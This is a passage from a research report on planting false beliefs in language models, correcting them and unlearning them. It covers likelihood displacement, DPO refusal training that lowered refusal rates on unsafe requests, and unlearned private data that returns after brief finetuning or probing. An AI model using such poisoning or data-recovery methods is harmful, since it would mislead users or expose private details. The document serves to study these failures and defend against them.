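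The correction did serious harm, which depended on the model having been misled, but it did not strengthen the false belief. Of the 825 boards played by the corrected misled models, only 25 ended with the planted capital, compared with about 103 expected from random picking. The models had lost the ability to use what they knew in this format. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. On questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group, which a model should be able to answer whichever of the two it believes in, their accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 86.1% for the corrected clean models.

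In a real application the difference might not matter, since a wrong decision is wrong whichever card it involves. But it does settle whether there was a rebound in this experiment. A developer who mistook the damage for a stubborn belief might add more of the same correction, which could well make things worse.

The experiment is also small. Tian and Rizoiu planned nine combinations of three models and three kinds of fact, but dropped six because the clean models couldn't play the game well enough. In two of the remaining three, the clean models deteriorated too, so the damage there can't be attributed to the earlier falsehoods. That leaves one small model, one kind of fact and three runs. The cause of the damage is also unknown. The researchers next want to vary one thing at a time, including how much of the truth the model keeps while it is being misled.

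### When the truth was there all along

There is already a hint that keeping the truth matters. In another study with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Tian and Rizoiu added 1,000 false statements per target and kept the 465 true ones. Correction then brought the direct preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and most of the decisions survived. The misled models' game score went from 88.8% to 82.7%. The values of Δ ran from −3.6 to +30.9 points, so there was no consistent harm. (Several of the clean models did poorly in this study, which makes the values hard to interpret, and the two studies also differ in other respects.)

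The correction did not completely remove the false capitals, however. The corrected misled models still preferred the true capital by a much smaller margin than the corrected clean models did. When the researchers told the models to use the false capital, the misled models complied on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models. A test of ordinary direct answers would have missed this residual influence.

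A falsehood may not fade if developers leave it out of later training. In this study, neutral training raised the number of false answers from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts, and the number rose in every run. In an earlier experiment with a single run, the model at first gave false answers to direct questions but described all twelve target capitals correctly in full sentences. After neutral training, some of the false capitals appeared in the sentences too.

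Both increases occurred in models that nobody had corrected, so neither is a rebound. They show that a belief can spread to new kinds of answer during training that never mentions it. If a developer corrected one kind of answer and then found the falsehood in another, the correction might not be the cause.

Training on true statements was much better at correcting direct answers. One Llama model and one Gemma model each received either a correction or an equal amount of fresh background text. After the background text, one model still stated the false capital for 11 of the 12 countries, and the other did so for all 12. After the correction, both described all 12 capitals truthfully, and the falsehoods did not return during four times as much further training on text that didn't mention the countries. Both also became worse at using facts to make decisions, but so did truthfully trained copies.

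### The number goes and the story stays

A false capital is a single claim, but real misinformation usually combines several, and they don't all fade together. Tian and Rizoiu's other main study used Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, many for lesser matters, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

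The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. The posts made up less than 2% of the training text. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly with prompts that didn't mention arson.

The models trained on the misleading posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 for those trained on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number of arrests as 183. Others gave it as 13, 18 or 133, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

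Tian and Rizoiu wrote versions of the posts that varied the number and the wording separately, to find out which part taught the story. Each version produced 12 answers.

| Number in the posts | Wording in the posts | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 | 5 |
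| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |

The models learned the number and the story independently. Correcting the number in a post while leaving "arrested for arson" in place would have done almost nothing to correct the story. Similarly, the supposed cause of the fire was what stayed with readers of the warehouse fire reports. The comparison is loose, because those readers had seen a retraction, whereas the "corrected" models here were trained on accurate posts from the start.

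Another result in the study looks very much like a belief growing stronger as it becomes harder to see. When the researchers asked how many people the police had charged, the models trained on misleading posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in only 3 at the end. A simple rule turned each reply into two decisions, based on whether the number was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. Wrong decisions still rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because many replies had changed from 183 to 133, which is also above both thresholds.

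But in the models trained on neutral text, wrong decisions rose even more, from 55 to 68. These models had never read the posts but often came up with 133 anyway. The misleading posts accounted for 23 more wrong decisions at the early point and 18 more at the end. As Tian and Rizoiu argue, the posts still influenced decisions after the models stopped giving that number, but this influence shrank a little.

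False claims can also become more common in models' writing while explicit endorsement of them becomes less common. In *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026), four language models wrote news articles over several rounds from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate material. Some writers received the previous round's articles as part of their material, while others received outside sources of the same length. Returning the articles made complete false claims 7.3 percentage points more common in the final round, but explicit endorsement of them 8.3 points less common. The articles increasingly attributed the false claim to others. An audit that counted only endorsements would have shown an improvement, even though the next writer received more of the false material than before. None of these models had any further training, so their longer-term beliefs did not change.

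### Asking a model to correct the error itself

Developers often tell a model in the prompt to correct any misinformation it finds, which is cheaper than training. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed eight models 300 false claims on their own, and the models corrected between 80 and 99% of them. They then put the same claims into routine work requests that specified a format and discouraged unrequested comments. The share of claims corrected fell from 96% to 10% for GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, and from 99% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

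The models hadn't lost the knowledge. An open model that Chen and colleagues examined assigned the false words about the same probability in the work request as in isolation. Some of the silence also came from following the instruction about comments. This matters when choosing downstream measures, because if a customer's request for oven software mentions 450°F, a program with that setting may show only that the model followed the request.

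Models can also overcorrect. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) asked models to choose between candidates, one of which had a special priority, and then withdrew the priority. Models often abandoned that candidate even when it had the highest score and was therefore still the right choice. This is the reverse of the continued influence effect. Targeted requests to reconsider helped only modestly and inconsistently.

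*Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a "backfire effect" from an instruction to correct misinformation. The researchers gave eight models mathematics problems that the models could normally solve, but inserted wrong equations into the questions. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, had an accuracy of 71.7% without the wrong equations, 40.7% with them, and 26.8% when it was also told to correct any misinformation. Five of the eight models did better with the instruction, and the other two did somewhat worse.

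With the instruction, the small model attempted corrections in 51.5% of cases, up from 2.25%, but nearly all of the added corrections were wrong or incomplete. The fall in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model was bad at correcting equations, not that it believed the original ones more firmly. Part of the fall may be unrelated to misinformation, since the same instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by about two points on problems that contained no wrong equations.

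Feng and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 worked examples that corrected the wrong equation in the first step of the reasoning. This raised its accuracy on problems with wrong equations from 85.6% to 95.1%, whereas only instructing the model to correct the equations had raised it to 88.2%. The timing of a correction also mattered. In Llama-3.2-1B, a true correction inserted after the first tenth of the reasoning could leave the model with a worse final answer than no correction.

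## Where does probability go when training pushes an answer down?

Training on true statements, as in the corrections of false capitals, raises the probability of the right answer. Many other removal methods instead lower the probability of a wrong answer. The probability taken from that answer has to go to other answers, and the method often doesn't specify which ones. If it goes to the same falsehood in different words, the model will pass a test that looks for the original wording while still stating the falsehood.

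### Why some displacement is unavoidable

A language model's last layer computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that a model can choose from only a few complete answers, with scores z₁, z₂ and so on. The probability of answer i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one, so when one answer becomes less probable, at least one other must become more probable.

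Suppose answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and training lowers A's score by 2 without changing the other scores. This multiplies A's share by exp(−2), or about 0.135, leaving shares of 0.081, 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing each share by their total, so that they add up to one again, gives probabilities of about 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. The probabilities of B and C have both roughly doubled, although their scores did not change.

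The training has worked if B is the truth, but if B is a paraphrase of the falsehood in A, most of the probability that A lost has gone to the same false belief in different words. In that case, the combined probability of the two false answers has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.79, but a developer who checks only A will see a fall from 0.60 to 0.17.

Real training changes the other scores too. The log probability of the targeted answer y is

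log p_y = z_y − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Its slope is 1 − p_y with respect to the answer's own score, and −p_k with respect to the score of any other answer k. To lower log p_y, training moves every score a small step against its slope. With a step size of η, the changes are

Δz_y = −η(1 − p_y) and Δz_k = +η p_k.

Every other answer's score therefore rises in proportion to its current probability. In the example, B's score rises three times as much as C's, so B gains even more than in the simple calculation. Pushing an answer down mainly raises the probability of whichever remaining answer was already most likely.

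### Three objectives that push answers down

Training minimises a quantity called a loss. In ordinary finetuning the loss is −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses the sign:

L_GA = log π(y|x).

Gradient ascent lowers the answer's log probability, which has no lower limit, so it keeps pushing long after the answer's probability is negligible. This can severely damage the model. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained this way that was asked what someone's parents did for a living and repeated the word "always" over and over.

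Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular form of preference training. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and compares the model with a copy saved before training, π_ref:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

Here σ is the same function as in Guess the Capital, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the saved copy. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. It therefore falls by the same amount whether training makes the preferred answer ten times less probable and the rejected one a thousand times less probable, or leaves the preferred answer alone and makes the rejected one a hundred times less probable.

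Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts this idea to unlearning, where there is an answer to remove but no preferred one:

L_NPO = (2/β) log( 1 + [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^β ).

NPO initially pushes the answer down as hard as gradient ascent does, but the push weakens as the answer becomes less probable. With β = 1, the push falls to about 18% of its initial strength once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was at the start. This makes NPO much more stable than gradient ascent, but neither method specifies what the model should output instead.

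### When training for "No" produces "Yes"

Several teams had noticed that DPO often makes the preferred answer less probable as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this drop in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement", and showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning. They call the displacement benign when the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

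One experiment used a single prompt at a time, with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Three models were first finetuned on the preferred words, and each was then trained with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
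|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes" and "yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

The first row is harmless because the answer still expresses agreement, but with a different token, such as one that begins with a space. In the other rows, the two words mean nearly the same thing, and some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

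Softmax alone can't explain this. When both answers are single words, DPO pushes the score of "No" up and the score of "Never" down, while its effects on all other words' scores cancel out. If the scores were independent, "No" would become more probable. But a model calculates each word's score by comparing a stored list of numbers for that word with one shared list of activations, so training that changes the activations changes every score.

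A made-up example with one number per word shows how this can go wrong. "Never" is −2, "No" is −1 and "Yes" is +1, and each word's score is its number multiplied by the activation. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the activation, because the direction from "Never" to "No" is positive. If the activation rises by 1, "Never" loses 2 points and "No" loses 1, which widens the gap between them as intended, but "Yes" gains 1. Razin and colleagues proved a more general version of this result, in which the words that gain most are those whose numbers point in the direction from the rejected word to the preferred one.

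### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues then tested whether this could undermine real safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two answers to every request in a standard set. A judge model labelled the answers, and refusals counted as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so another model picked the better one.

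The only purpose of DPO on these pairs was to make the models refuse, but both models refused less often afterward. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on requests held back from training.

Of the experiments on models described so far, this one comes closest to showing removal training produce more of what it was meant to remove. It had no comparison with neutral training, so the result doesn't strictly meet the definition of a rebound. But DPO on a different set of pairs, with answers from many models and labels from human raters, caused no such drop, so the choice of pairs was probably responsible. A developer who repeated the refusal test would have noticed the damage immediately, whereas a test with questions only about the temperature could miss a rebound in oven software.

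To identify the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues developed a similarity score, called CHES. They add up the model's last-layer activations at each position in an answer, which gives a total H⁺ for the preferred answer and H⁻ for the rejected one. The score is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺,

where the dot multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. A high score means that the two answers look alike to the model, so that pushing one down also drags down the other.

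When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs, preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the losses. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding a term to the training loss that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

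### The squeezing effect

Razin and colleagues looked at pairs that are too similar. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found a different problem, which they call the squeezing effect. It is worst when training pushes down an answer that the model was already unlikely to give. They proved that in a simple softmax classifier, pushing an answer down always lowers its probability and raises that of the most probable other answer. The rest may rise or fall. If the probabilities are spread evenly, all the other answers gain equally, but if one answer dominates, its probability can rise while all the others fall.

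The next table applies the formulas above to an invented model that answers a question about baking temperature. Each training step changes the targeted answer's score by 2, and the other scores change as the formulas specify.

| Training step | "450°F" (false) | "350°F" (true) | "Four hundred and fifty" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Push down "450°F" | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
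| Push down "Four hundred and fifty" | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Push up "350°F" | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

In the third row, the developer penalises one wording of a false answer, and the model becomes more likely to state the falsehood. The combined probability of the two false answers rises from 0.70 to about 0.80, and the probability of the true answer falls from 0.30 to 0.20. This happens because the model rarely uses the penalised wording, which might come from a ready-made dataset, and the wording it uses most gains the most probability.

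A real model would probably do better than this because it processes the two false answers similarly, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. Ren and Sutherland saw this with DPO. The probability of paraphrases of rejected answers fell faster than that of paraphrases of preferred answers, although neither kind of paraphrase was in the training data.

But they did find signs of squeezing in real models. When they trained several small Pythia and Qwen models with DPO on 5,000 examples, the probabilities of preferred answers, rejected answers, paraphrases and unrelated text all eventually fell. To find out where the probability had gone, they added up the log probabilities of the model's most probable next token at each position in the preferred answer. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight rounds of training, faster than the preferred answers had risen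 in ordinary finetuning. Because the most probable token can change between rounds, this shows that the models became more certain of their first choices, but not that any particular answer became more likely.

Their counterintuitive remedy was to finetune the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that DPO would no longer be pushing down improbable answers. A model trained this way started out slightly worse than the usual kind, but after four rounds of DPO it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. For a false belief, this would mean teaching the model the falsehood more firmly before removing it, which few developers would want to try. It is simpler to collect the false answers that the model itself gives and penalise those.

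### How serious is it in practice?

Later work has confirmed the squeezing effect. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a toy classifier with three options to choose the first, then trained it against the second. The probabilities of the second and third options fell, and only that of the first rose. They also tracked the most confident answers of two small language models during DPO, and found that a modified training method stopped these answers from gaining probability.

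But a preferred answer can lose a great deal of probability without any important change in what the model writes. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined the change token by token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most tokens' log probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the worst-affected token in an answer typically lost about 10, making it about 22,000 times less probable. One such token makes that exact answer very unlikely, even if the model would now write the same answer with one different word. Im and colleagues think this explains why DPO usually improves models' answers despite the displacement. It also means that a fall in the probability of a particular true sentence is weak evidence that a model has stopped believing it.

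Training can improve a model by displacing probability from its wrong answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems by penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones. Qwen3-4B then solved 94.0% of test problems on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% under a standard method that does both. The penalties moved probability to the models' other plausible answers, in proportion to how probable those already were, and many of them were right. This is the case in the second row of the baking table, where the right answer is already probable but a wrong one is more probable.

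The wrong answers in that experiment came from the model itself, which avoids the worst of the squeezing effect but not all displacement. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies a method in which a model writes several answers to each question, and training rewards the right ones and penalises the wrong ones. For some questions, the right answers barely gained probability or even lost some. The wrong answers to these questions were often nearly correct, so penalising them also penalised many of the steps that the right answers needed. Even so, dropping the penalties altogether made average performance 1.3% worse. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports the same problem in models trained to use search tools, and its analysis predicts that the problem gets worse when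 wrong answers are improbable or resemble right ones.

### The same fact in other words

When training pushes down a wrong answer in mathematics, the next most probable answer has a good chance of being right, but when a developer wants a model to forget a fact, the next one is likely to be the same fact in other words.

Li and colleagues give an example from TOFU, a benchmark that tests whether models can forget facts about invented authors. When asked what language one author usually writes in, the original model answered that she writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO cut the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of overlapping wording fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But the new answer, "She mainly writes in English," still contained the fact that the model was meant to forget.

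To find out how common this was, they collected a variety of answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. The most probable fifth were the closest in meaning to the answers that the model was supposed to forget. Early in training, gradient ascent and NPO both made these close alternatives more probable. Gradient ascent later damaged the model so badly that their probability fell too, but under NPO it remained elevated. The answers after NPO were also much closer in meaning to the originals than those of a model never trained on the facts.

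Training meant to remove the fact therefore made some ways of stating it more probable. That doesn't mean the fact as a whole became more probable, since the original sentence lost a lot of probability at the same time. In the example with answers A, B and C, the paraphrase's probability doubled while the total for the falsehood fell. To tell whether a belief has grown stronger, researchers would need to add up the probabilities of all the answers that express it, or at least sample many answers and judge what they mean.

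Li and colleagues' solution is to have the model produce its own most confident answers and include them in the material to be forgotten. They tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy fell from 64% to 26%, compared with 27% for NPO, so the gain in forgetting was small. The larger difference was in general knowledge, where accuracy fell from 58% to 54% with their method and to 44% with NPO. (Whether knowledge that fails to appear in such tests is really gone is a separate question.)

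### Giving the probability somewhere to go

Another approach is to control where the probability goes, most simply by rewarding the right answer, as in the last row of the baking table. Rewarding an answer reverses the signs in the softmax formulas, so the scores of the other answers fall in proportion to their probability, and the most probable false answer falls most. Supplying the right answer therefore has an advantage over penalising a wrong one, much as a replacement cause helped readers of the warehouse fire story.

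Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, combined rewards and penalties to stop models from inventing names of software packages. Models that write code sometimes tell users to install a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can then publish malicious software under the invented name. Spracklen and colleagues used NPO to penalise only the tokens of invented names, and rewarded the tokens of real package names. They kept searching for new prompts that led the model to invent names. The rate of invented packages fell by 88%, and the model did about as well as before on standard coding tests.

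Other teams have changed the DPO loss itself. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the term meant to keep the model close to its saved copy. They showed that DPO has the same loss as a version in which this term covers only the answers in the training pairs. If t is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, the penalty in that version is t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. Under mild assumptions, the best solution to that version lowers both answers in a pair to at most 37% of their original probability. Pipano and colleagues replaced the penalty with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. This reduced displacement in their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the model did about as well as with DPO. They proved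 that the penalty's lowest point must be at 1 or above to prevent displacement, but not that this is sufficient.

Im and colleagues penalize any change in the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers, so that what the rejected answer loses tends to go to the preferred one. Researchers still disagree about whether to discard answer pairs that are too similar. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues for keeping them and reports better results than two earlier changes to the loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for DPO and similar methods.

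### How this differs from rebounds in people

Squeezing occurred in Luo and colleagues' toy classifier, whose three options had no meaning. Displacement needs only probabilities that add up to one and training that pushes some of them down. The psychological explanations of backfire and thought suppression each require monitoring for a forbidden thought, finding a repeated claim more familiar, or wanting to defend a worldview, and the classifier does none of these.

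In a white bear rebound, the suppressed thought itself comes back, whereas in the simple softmax case, the answer that training pushes down always becomes less probable and a different answer gains. Researchers can make a good guess at which answer will gain by checking, before training, what else the model was likely to say. For example, if the developer penalises one stereotype, the next most probable answer may be another stereotype.

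This arithmetic applies only within a single prompt. The probabilities of all possible answers to "How hot should the oven be?" add up to one, and the probabilities of all possible replies to a request for oven software add up to one separately, so lowering the probability of "450°F" in the first doesn't force it up in the second. Training on one prompt affects the other only through the parameters they share, and it usually moves similar cases in the same direction. When Ren and Sutherland trained a network to recognise a handwritten 4, it also became more likely to label images of a 9 as a 4.

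Training that makes "450°F" less likely as a direct answer should therefore usually make it less likely in the oven code too, or have little effect there. The code would get worse only if the changes to shared parameters made "450°F" more likely there, a reversal like the one in which training for "No" over "Never" produced "Yes". Razin and colleagues found that reversal in answers to the same prompt they had trained on. None of these experiments planted a false belief, made it less likely in direct answers and then tested for it in a different kind of task.

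## Does unlearning erase knowledge, and does it come back?

Researchers who study unlearning routinely test whether a removed fact survives outside the questions used to remove it. They ask about it indirectly, search the model's activations for it, and check whether it returns during later training. Most of these researchers remove true facts, such as people's email addresses, rather than false beliefs, but the training methods are largely the same.

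### The retrained model as the standard

The surest way to remove data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data, but this is usually too expensive. Unlearning methods try to get the same result at lower cost, and researchers judge them by how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one. An unlearned model can fall short of this standard by still producing an email address from the removed data, or by producing gibberish where a retrained model would make a plausible guess.

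A retrained model hasn't gone through removal training, so it isn't quite the comparison this report uses to define residual influence. Some of the gap between a retrained model and an unlearned one may be general damage from that training.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, worked on a small enough scale to include such a model. They finetuned Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, and finetuned a second copy on the news alone. They then applied 19 unlearning methods to the first copy, giving each method a fifth of the private records. Finally, they asked every model for private details such as email addresses: directly, with a few examples in the prompt, and after briefly finetuning the model on a small number of records. The table gives the share of details that each model revealed. (The first two rows cover all the records, and the others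 only the fifth used for unlearning.)

| Model | Asked directly | With examples in the prompt | After brief finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the emails | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Retrained without them | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| DPO | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Finetuned on "I don't know" | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% |
| Finetuned on random answers and the news | 40.7% | 36.1% | 65.1% |

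On direct questions, the NPO model scores within half a point of the retrained model. After brief finetuning, it outputs 57% of the details, compared with 13% for the retrained model, so a trace of the emails must have survived. The 13% may come from guessing, since an address often follows from a name, or from Llama's pretraining data, which may include the emails because they have long been public. The return of the details is reversion rather than a rebound, because the original model output slightly more, 61%, after the same finetuning.

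RMU, which pushes the activations for unwanted text away from their usual values, came closest to the standard even though it received more finetuning than NPO. But its score on questions about the news fell from 27 to 8.

Approximate methods do well on direct questions because they train on such questions. The loss falls once the listed answers become improbable, even if the model keeps the information behind them. Chen and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning and found that most methods had mainly changed the last layers. The earlier layers were largely intact, so a little finetuning could put them back to use.

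### When unlearning reveals more than before

The last two rows of the table look like a rebound. Training on random answers was supposed to overwrite the private details, but the share of them the model revealed on direct questions rose from 14.5% to 40.7%. After brief finetuning, 13 of the 19 methods ended above the original model's 60.6%.

No model received an equal amount of neutral training, though. A simpler explanation is that practice at answering questions in the right format may bring out more of what the model already knows, even if the practice answers are wrong. The original model gave 14.5% of the details when asked but could give 60.6% after brief finetuning, so it knew far more than it first gave. The increase also did not appear on a second dataset, about invented authors, where a plainer version of the random-answer method cut direct recall from 42.5% to 10.7%, although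 the same version had raised it to 30.7% on the Enron emails.

Neutral training that uses the same question format with unrelated people could settle this. If that training also raised the figure to about 40%, the method would have failed to remove the details but would not have strengthened them.

### What the hidden layers keep

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that information can be present in the activations without affecting the output. Their proof uses a property of softmax, the function that turns the last layer's scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

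Suppose one activation is +1 if an author was born in Kuwait and −1 if she was born in Taiwan. If the last layer adds this number to the score of every token in the vocabulary, the output probabilities will be the same in both cases, but anyone who can read the activation can still tell where she was born.

More generally, the last layer may respond slightly unevenly to a change in some direction in the activations. Call this unevenness ε. Let μ be the average position along that direction for each possible answer, and τ² the variance of random noise along it. Reisizadeh and colleagues assume that the noise follows a normal distribution and does not depend on the answer, and then derive two bounds:

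information about the answer in the output ≤ ε² Var(μ),

information about the answer in the activations ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²).

Information here means how much seeing the output or the activations reduces uncertainty about the answer, and N(μ) measures how spread out the values of μ are. The first bound depends on the last layer through ε, but the second doesn't. Unlearning could therefore bring ε, and with it the information in the output, to zero without removing any information from the activations.

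This proves that hiding is possible, but real methods may not work this way. To test them, the researchers trained a new output layer for each of a model's layers. Each one learned to produce the removed answers from the activations on 80% of the forgotten questions and was tested on the other 20%. One question asked for the year of a party mentioned in a news article. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the new output layer at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. On passages of news text, the unlearned models' own outputs reproduced almost nothing word for word, while the new output layers recovered substantial amounts from several layers.

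RMU's results depended heavily on the test. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, it had appeared to forget more than NPO, with an accuracy of 31.2% compared with 42.5%. But when the new output layers wrote free answers, they recovered much more knowledge from RMU's activations than from the other methods'.

Reisizadeh and colleagues report no results from a retrained model for these tests, so it isn't clear how much information the new output layers extracted from the activations and how much they learned during their own training. In one dataset, all 400 questions were about the same 20 invented authors, so training on 320 of the questions could help with the other 80. Information that only a specially trained layer can extract is also not enough to count as a belief, since the model may not use it.

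In two other tests, an unlearned model outscored the original. A variant of NPO cut the score for reciting removed news text from 56.3 to 13.9, but brief training on part of that text raised it to 78.9. The original model did not get this extra training, which might have raised its score just as much. RMU lowered the score for single answers about the invented authors from 26.7 to 17.4, but when the researchers drew 64 answers to each question and looked for any leak among them, the RMU model scored 96.7 and the original 84.3. This increase may reflect more varied answers rather than stronger knowledge, since variety gives a model more chances to hit on the right one. Both results are worth repeating with a neutral-training control.

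The researchers also tried to remove the information itself by training new output layers during unlearning and changing the model so that those layers failed. Some of the removed news text still came back after later training on part of it, but this model's recitation score was 26.8, compared with 39.5 for the next best method.

### Finding a person without the name

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests forgetting with questions that never name the person. Each question describes someone by one fact and asks which of several other facts is true of the same person. For example, it may describe "the subject" as the person behind the Hyperloop concept, and the right answer mentions the company Neuralink. The model has to work out that the subject is Elon Musk, or know that the two facts belong together. The wrong options are facts about other people of the same gender and a similar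 age, because models had used pronouns and dates as shortcuts in earlier versions of the benchmark.

They trained Qwen3-8B to forget Musk with three methods, then tested it on indirect questions that it had previously answered correctly by identifying him in its written reasoning. After NPO, the overlap between its answers to direct questions and the true answers fell from 0.31 to 0.11. It still answered 65% of the indirect questions correctly and named Musk in its reasoning on 92% of them. With the other two methods, the overlap fell only to 0.27 and 0.28, so they are weaker examples of knowledge that only indirect questions can reveal.

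This is good evidence of a residue, because a model that had never read about Musk could not name him. The accuracy figure is harder to interpret, because the model's accuracy on similar people, whom it was supposed to remember, also fell after NPO, from 100% to 76%. Most of the 35-point fall for Musk could therefore be general damage. An ordinary Llama model did appear to forget him, with accuracy of 35 to 40%, but its accuracy on the other people also fell, to between 37% and 52%.

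Maharjan and Liu also told the unlearned Qwen model not to mention the subject's name while reasoning. On 50 questions that it had just answered correctly, accuracy fell to 63%. They conclude that the model needs the name to connect the facts. That is plausible, but they did not test whether another restriction on its reasoning would have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

For less famous people, by contrast, unlearned models never gave the name in their reasoning but still chose the right fact 60 to 90% of the time. The models may link the two facts without going through the name, or they may guess from what usually goes together, as a retrained model could. The test included only questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning, so it could detect remaining knowledge but not a rise in accuracy above the original level.

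### Which facts leak

A developer would like to know before unlearning which facts are likely to survive. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether this depends on entanglement, meaning how closely a fact is connected to others. They drew a network of the people, places and things in the Harry Potter books, linking those that appear together, and another for US senators from 2000 to 2010. They then scored each question by the names in it:

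entanglement = Σ (times the name appears) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central name).

A question that names Harry Potter once, and once a minor character two steps from any central name, scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72.

The experiment used four models and 1,200 questions about each subject. Before unlearning, the models were more likely to answer high-scoring questions correctly, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Unlearning by finetuning on generic text in place of the facts weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Unlearning by gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing unrelated answers, reversed them to between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that the first method covers up knowledge that is still there, while the second damages parameters that many connected facts share.

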